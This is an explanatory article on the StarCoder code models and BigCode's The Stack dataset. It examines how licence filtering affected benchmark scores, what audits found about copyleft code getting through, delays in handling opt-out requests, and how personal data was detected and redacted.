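The permissive-license filter lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on HumanEval and 6 to 7 on MBPP. With near-duplicates removed, the drop was about 16% of the HumanEval score and 31% of the MBPP score. Only one model was trained per dataset, so some of the variation is chance. For example, removing the test problems from the training data raised one HumanEval score by 0.7 points and lowered the other by 1.1. But the permissive model did worse in all five pairs, and the MBPP gaps are much too large to be noise of that size.

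Kocetkov and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison. After they removed near-duplicates, their model trained on permissively licensed code scored 13.94 on HumanEval, slightly above the 13.17 of an OpenAI Codex model of similar size. Permissive data was therefore good enough to match earlier work, but the licence filter may still have lowered performance, because removing near-duplicates helped the all-licence model just as much.

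The filter changes the amount of data as well as the kind. It reduced the Python files from 738 GB to 191 GB, and removing near-duplicates left 80 GB. At about three characters per token, 236 billion tokens is roughly 700 GB, so the last model must have gone over its data about nine times. BigCode later limited StarCoder2 to about five passes. Some of the loss in performance may therefore come from repetition, but the experiment does not show how much. A developer deciding whether to filter by licence only needs to know the combined effect of having less data and a different kind of data.

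BigCode's software found no licence in 82% of the repositories the project had downloaded, so most of the excluded repositories had no detected licence rather than a copyleft one. The experiment therefore measures the combined loss in performance from leaving out copyleft and unlicensed code. The loss would be different for a project that left out only one of them.

The result also may not hold for a model 44 times as large. A larger model can learn more, so a shortage of data might hurt it more. On the other hand, StarCoder trained on 86 languages as well as issues and commits, which may have made up for some of the missing Python. StarCoderBase's scores in several popular languages were still rising when training ended after four passes, so it could have improved further on the same permissive data. Li and colleagues did not train a version of StarCoder on code regardless of licence, which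 is the only direct way to test how much the restriction lowered its performance.

The loss in performance probably varied by language too. Across 30 languages the filter kept about a tenth of the data, but kept half of the Rust code, a quarter of the Python, 3% of the TypeScript and 1% of the SQL. Kocetkov and colleagues tested only Python and said larger models and other languages needed further research.

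### What researchers learned from the open data

Because BigCode published its training data, researchers could study how a model's skill depends on what it trained on. Li and colleagues plotted StarCoderBase's score in each language against the logarithm of the amount of data for that language. At the end of training, a straight line accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.51). Over the last fifth of the run, scores improved only in languages with more than about 1 GB of data, and the score in the R language fell. The model solved R problems at one checkpoint and failed the same problems at the next because of small mistakes, such as missing an edge case.

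Training for longer on the rarer languages did not fix this pattern in one experiment. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, trained a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoderBase for three more passes over the Lua, OCaml or Racket-related code in The Stack. The model's performance barely improved on OCaml and Racket, and it got worse on Lua.

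They had more success by making new examples from Python. They began with 22 million Python functions from The Stack, kept the well-documented ones and had StarCoder write tests for them, which left 133,168 functions with thorough tests. StarCoderBase then translated each function into the rarer language at least 50 times. Most of these translations were likely to be wrong, so the researchers kept only those that passed the tests, which an ordinary program could translate reliably without a language model. Further training on these examples improved the model in all five languages they tried, and also improved larger models, including Meta's 70-billion-parameter Code Llama.

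Cassano and colleagues say they could have done this work only with StarCoder, because no other code model had open training data. They needed the data to compare their method with further training on the original code, and to check that the data did not contain their test problems. They also found that BigCode had mistakenly left out the main file extension for Racket, so the Racket portion was mostly documentation. The amount of data recorded for a language can therefore be a poor guide to how much code the model learned from.

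Later work has used the newer dataset in similar ways. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) searches The Stack v2 for the buggy and fixed code from 16,899 Java bugs to estimate which versions a model may have trained on. It can then compare that exposure with the model's preference for buggy or correct code.

### StarCoder2 and later models

BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024, in sizes of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Its training set was four times as large as StarCoder's and, for the first time, included code with no licence (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024). BigCode trained the models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens. The largest scored 46.3 on HumanEval and 33.8 on DS-1000, compared with 29.3 and 23.8 for StarCoderBase. The smallest, a fifth of StarCoderBase's size, also beat it on HumanEval and MBPP.

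These gains don't measure the value of unlicensed code, because BigCode changed the sources, the cleaning and the length of training at the same time. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 beat Code Llama's 13-billion version, which scored 37.8 on HumanEval, and Lozhkov and colleagues call it the best model of its size by a wide margin. But DeepSeekCoder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 47.6 on HumanEval with only 6.7 billion parameters, and it led StarCoder2 on MBPP by 70.2 to 66.2. StarCoder2 did better than the 6.7-billion version on DS-1000, and it beat the 33-billion version in Lua and D.

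HumanEval is now too easy to distinguish between the best models. By November 2025 they were solving over 95% of its problems, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field. Developers have moved on to tests in which a model works as an agent on longer software tasks.

On those tests, the best models with downloadable weights trail the leading proprietary ones, by much more on some tasks than on others. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported results for one such model, Kimi K3, in *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026). Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 68.5% on DeepSWE 1.1, close to the 74.1% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work at a command line, Kimi K3 scored 21.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

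American open-weight models were further behind. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (November 2026) lists three, the best of which scored 6.2% on the company's FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3%, and Anthropic's small proprietary model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 27.7%.

In February 2024, Lozhkov and colleagues noted that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder had released weights without disclosing what they trained on. The supply of open code has still grown. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in July 2026, contains more than 110 terabytes from 224 million repositories, and its training subset has about 4.9 trillion tokens, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. That is nearly 20 times the size of StarCoder's training set, so a developer willing to disclose its data now has far more to work with than BigCode did in 2023.

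## Whether the licence filter, opt-out and redaction worked

### The licence filter

BigCode filtered code by the licence of the repository it came from. The GitHub archive it used already listed a licence for about 12% of repositories. For the rest, BigCode used a program to guess the licence. According to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, a file stayed in the dataset if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence.

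Version 1.0 of The Stack accepted 18 licences, including three weak copyleft ones (MPL, EPL and LGPL). These allow the code to be used inside software under other terms, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the code must share the changes. Version 1.1 dropped the three and extended the list to 193 permissive licences. Version 1.2, which was used for StarCoder, also accepted only permissive licences.

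The licence filter misses non-permissive code that has been copied into a permissively licensed project. If a programmer pastes a GPL file into an MIT-licensed project, the GPL still covers the file, but BigCode's rule lets it in because one repository that contains it is permissive. Excluding the original GPL repository doesn't remove the copy. For this reason, *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training dataset built mainly from permissively licensed text, calls the filter a heuristic and warns about third-party libraries bundled into permissive projects. The dataset's developers still used 26.6 billion tokens from The Stack because it was the largest public collection that anyone had tried to limit to permissive code.

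Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, measured the problem in six public datasets. They downloaded about 35 million files from GitHub projects under the GPL or AGPL, two strong copyleft licences, and looked for exact copies in each dataset. They also searched the comment at the top of each dataset file for the names of those licences. Popescu (2025), in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, gives the results as shares of each dataset's files:

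| Dataset | Limited to permissive licences | Exact copy in a GPL or AGPL project | GPL or AGPL in the opening comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | yes | 6.14% | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | yes | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | no | 4.81% | 6.56% |
| CodeClippy | no | 11.24% | 3.97% |
| CodeParrot | no | 14.34% | 15.21% |
| The Pile | no | 22.80% | 4.56% |

The 16.1 million files in The Stack that are exact copies are not necessarily all licence violations. Permissive licences allow reuse in GPL projects, so many of the matches may be MIT files that developers copied into GPL projects. The audit did not check which copy came first.

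The comments at the top of files are better evidence. About 2.1 million files in The Stack name a strong copyleft licence there, though some may let users choose between the GPL and a permissive licence. Such files are between a fifth and a twentieth as common as in the four datasets with no licence limit, which suggests that BigCode's filter removed most of the openly labelled copyleft code. Popescu does not say which release of The Stack he tested, so the figures may differ somewhat for StarCoder's version.

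The same audit found 5.1 million opening comments in The Stack with wording that seemed to restrict copying. That count is probably too high, because one of the search phrases, "following conditions are met", is standard wording in the permissive BSD licences.

Exact matching also misses slightly edited files. Popescu later compared about 3 million distinct Java files from GPL and AGPL projects with The Stack v2. About 0.9 million had an exact copy there, and another 0.8 million had a near-duplicate.

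Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, tried to establish which copy of each file came first. They used World of Code, a research archive of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public projects. For each of the 583 million distinct files in The Stack v2, they looked up every project that had contained it and treated the project that committed it first as its origin. They then compared that project and its licence with those BigCode had recorded.

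About 90 million files, or 15.5%, appeared in more than one project. For 67.4% of these, BigCode had recorded a different project from the one where the file first appeared. (A summary box in the paper misprints this as 64.41%.) A wrong origin affects the licence only if the two projects have different terms, which was the case for 36.9% of the files with a wrong origin, or 22.5 million:

| Licence recorded in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest project | Files |
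|---|---|---|
| Permissive | none | 10.3 million |
| None | permissive | 9.3 million |
| None | restrictive | 1.9 million |
| Permissive | restrictive | 1.0 million |

The 2.9 million files from projects with restrictive licences make up 0.5% of the dataset. BigCode had labelled 1.0 million of them permissive, and only these are licence filter failures relevant to StarCoder, because version 1 excluded repositories with no detected licence. Even these may not all be violations, because Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that a file has the licence of the project where it first appeared. A file can have its own licence, and an author can publish the same file twice on different terms.

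The filter therefore greatly reduced the amount of copyleft code without eliminating it. That may satisfy a developer who wants to respect most programmers' choices, but not a company that needs to know the licence of every file. A later project, Common Pile's *Stack V2*, filtered version 2 again and kept a repository with several licences only if all of them were on an approved list. This rule is stricter, but it relies on BigCode's licence detection, so it cannot catch a copied file that has lost its licence notice.

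### The opt-out

BigCode introduced the "Am I in The Stack" tool and a formal opt-out procedure on 15 November 2022, according to its *Milestones*. Programmers who find their repositories with the tool can open a request on GitHub to remove some or all of them, as well as their commits and issue threads. BigCode checks that the person owns the repositories, leaves them out of the next version of the dataset, and keeps a record of the request so that the code does not return later. BigCode said in *Datasets* that it planned an update every three months. If it could no longer maintain the dataset, it would stop distributing it in its current form and restrict its use, including for training new models.

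The opt-out process worked fairly quickly at first. Version 1.1, which BigCode released on 1 December 2022, left out code whose owners had asked for removal by 15 November. Version 1.2 covered requests made up to 9 February 2023, and BigCode removed those repositories from the accompanying metadata on 13 March, as the commit history of BigCode's *the-stack-metadata* (2023) shows. When BigCode processed StarCoder's training data, it removed the repositories of the 44 people who had opted out by then, from both the code and the separate set of commits.

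Requests then came in much faster than BigCode dealt with them. A commenter in *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 and thought even the earliest were still waiting. A developer who posts as scy found that 99.8% of the requests were still open, some from March 2023. An open request does not prove that BigCode ignored it, since someone could remove the code without closing the request.

BigCode's own list of releases shows that the complaint was justified for version 1. Version 1.3, the next release after 1.2, removed repositories whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026. Someone who opted out in March 2023 therefore waited more than three years for a version 1 release without their code. Under the three-month plan, BigCode would have published about 13 updates between the cut-off dates for these two releases.

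BigCode acted sooner on at least some requests concerning version 2. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer who posts as arborelia reported that, according to "Am I in The Stack", version 2.1 no longer contained their code. But Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which did contain it, and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that version.

People who download The Stack must agree to replace their copy when BigCode announces a newer usable version. BigCode promises to notify them by email, but it has no practical way to check what they keep. The terms apply only to copies of the dataset and do not require anyone to retrain a model.

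Removal can also miss copies inside the dataset, because BigCode removes repositories rather than every file with the same contents. If someone else has pasted the code into their own project, the original author cannot opt that repository out because they do not own it. A participant in the NixOS thread asked whether each fork counted as a separate repository, and nobody answered. For version 3, Hugging Face downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars, which leaves out many copies but does not affect code pasted into unrelated projects.

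An opt-out request made after training cannot change what StarCoder learned. The Turing Way's case study of BigCode describes removing specific information from trained weights as an open technical problem. Only retraining without the code is sure to remove it, and for StarCoderBase that would take another 320,000 GPU-hours. One participant in the NixOS thread saw little point in opting out now, since commercial coding agents had probably trained on the data already. The contributor who wanted to leave replied that a request had no downside and might keep the code out of future models.

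### Removing personal data

Public code contains email addresses, passwords and access keys that programmers published by mistake or without much thought. SantaCoder's developers had searched for some of these with regular expressions, which match text by its pattern. This works well for email addresses but badly for keys, which look like many other strings of random characters.

For StarCoder, BigCode trained a model to detect personal data from its context. Li and colleagues hired 1,399 people in 35 countries through Toloka, a crowd-work platform, to mark personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. The workers earned $7.30 an hour and marked 22,950 items. BigCode used about two-thirds of the files to train the model, which has 125 million parameters, and tested it on 4,000 others.

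The marked files contained only a few hundred keys, so Li and colleagues had two earlier models label another 18,000 files for training. Many of the keys and passwords these models found were false positives, so the team kept only those that came within 100 characters after a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd". Training the detector on these examples before the marked files raised its recall on keys from 53% to 81%.

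Recall is the share of real items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The final detector beat the older method on both measures for all three types of data that the older method covered:

| Type of data | Older method: precision | Older method: recall | Detector: precision | Detector: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
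| IP addresses | 71.3% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Keys | 3.6% | 49.2% | 62.4% | 80.8% |
| Passwords | not covered | not covered | 70.9% | 96.0% |
| Names | not covered | not covered | 86.5% | 97.4% |

In a set of files with 1,000 real keys, the detector's 81% recall means it would find about 810 and miss 190. At 62% precision, it would also flag about 490 strings that are not keys. The older method would find about 490 of the keys and raise roughly 13,000 false alarms.

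The key scores are uncertain, partly because the test files contained only 118 keys. Chance alone could have moved recall by about seven points in either direction. Keys were also more common in the test than in ordinary code, because BigCode had chosen more than half of the 12,000 files after automatic tools found likely personal data in them. In ordinary code, a larger share of the detector's finds would be false. BigCode tried to compensate by ignoring supposed keys that were shorter than nine characters or did not look like gibberish.

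Missing a key is more serious than a false alarm, because a model might repeat the key to a stranger, while a false alarm only replaces a harmless string with a placeholder. Judged by missed keys, the new detector was a large improvement, though it still missed a fifth of them, which is a lot. The scores do not measure how often StarCoder reproduces a real key.

BigCode deliberately left some personal data in the dataset. It did not redact usernames in source files because its detector was poor at recognising them, and it redacted names only if they contained a space. In GitHub issues, it replaced participants' usernames with numbers but kept mentions of anyone else.

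Redaction also made it harder to credit programmers. Over half of the names that the annotators marked were in licence headers, where authors usually put them on purpose. Li and colleagues thought such names might not need masking, but the detector could not reliably separate them from private ones, so BigCode did not make the distinction. The MIT licence requires credit to appear in copyright notices, but BigCode removed many of the names in those notices before training StarCoder on the code.

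### Tracing copied code

BigCode offered a separate tool to help users give credit when StarCoder repeats its training data. Katzy and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which 81% of StarCoder's top 100 outputs were direct copies of code on GitHub. This shows that the model can copy, but it doesn't estimate how often it does so in ordinary use, because the figure covers a small, ranked selection.

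The tool first checks whether an output contains text from the training data. It uses a Bloom filter, which compactly records which strings are in a set without storing them. For each 50-character string in the training data, several hash functions pick positions in a long row of zeros, and the program changes those zeros to ones. To check a new string, the program finds its positions the same way. If any of them is still zero, the string is not in the set. If all are ones, it probably is, although other strings may have changed the same positions.

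A match shows that the text is probably in the training data but not which file it came from. To find the file, the user can search an index that ranks the training files by the words they share with the output, giving more weight to rare words. The user can then look up the repository and its licence.

The first check needs an exact match, so changing a variable name every few dozen characters avoids it. It can also flag standard passages that appear in thousands of projects and that nobody expects credit for. Even when it finds real copying, the search may lead to the wrong author. If a file appears in several permissive repositories, version 1 of The Stack displays only the first in alphabetical order. For version 2, Jahanshahi and Mockus measured how often the recorded project differs from the earliest one.

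BigCode built the tool into its demonstration extension for the code editor VS Code. Anyone who runs StarCoder in another program has to add a similar check, since the weights do not include one.

### The rules in versions 2 and 3

Since version 2, The Stack has included files for which BigCode's software detects no licence. Version 1 had excluded most repositories for this reason, so the change made a very large amount of code eligible. Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that, under copyright law, code without a licence is "all rights reserved" by default. Some of these files do have a permissive licence that the software missed, such as the 9.3 million in their audit whose earliest project had a permissive licence. But scy found 91 of their own repositories in version 2, and many of those had no open-source licence.

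BigCode originally defended its use of code by pointing to the licences programmers had chosen, but that defence does not cover programmers who never chose one. In the documentation for version 3, Hugging Face says that publishing the data makes research on code models easier to reproduce, but gives no specific reason for including unlicensed code. It tells users to follow each file's original licence, but unlicensed files have none. Within the project's rules, the owners of such code can express a choice only by opting out, and they can do that only if they hear about the dataset.

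The newer versions handle mixed projects better. Software looks for files with names such as LICENSE, COPYING or README and applies any licence it finds there to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. If an MIT project contains a GPL library in a folder with its own licence file, Hugging Face now excludes the library and can keep the rest. But the documentation does not describe a search of the comments in ordinary source files, so a single GPL file pasted into an MIT project could still get through, even with the GPL notice at the top.

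Hugging Face published version 3 in two forms in July 2026, and only the training subset is redacted. It went through the same detector as version 2, and Hugging Face warns that some sensitive data may remain. The full corpus, meant for teams that want to do their own filtering, contains the files as the crawler found them. Hugging Face warns that these may include passwords and access keys, and makes users responsible for redacting any data they take from it.

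All of this material was already public on GitHub. The crawler collected only the current version of each project, so a key deleted before the crawl ended in August 2025 may be absent. If the crawler did collect a key, deleting it from GitHub afterwards does not remove it from the corpus or from other people's copies, so its owner has to cancel the key.
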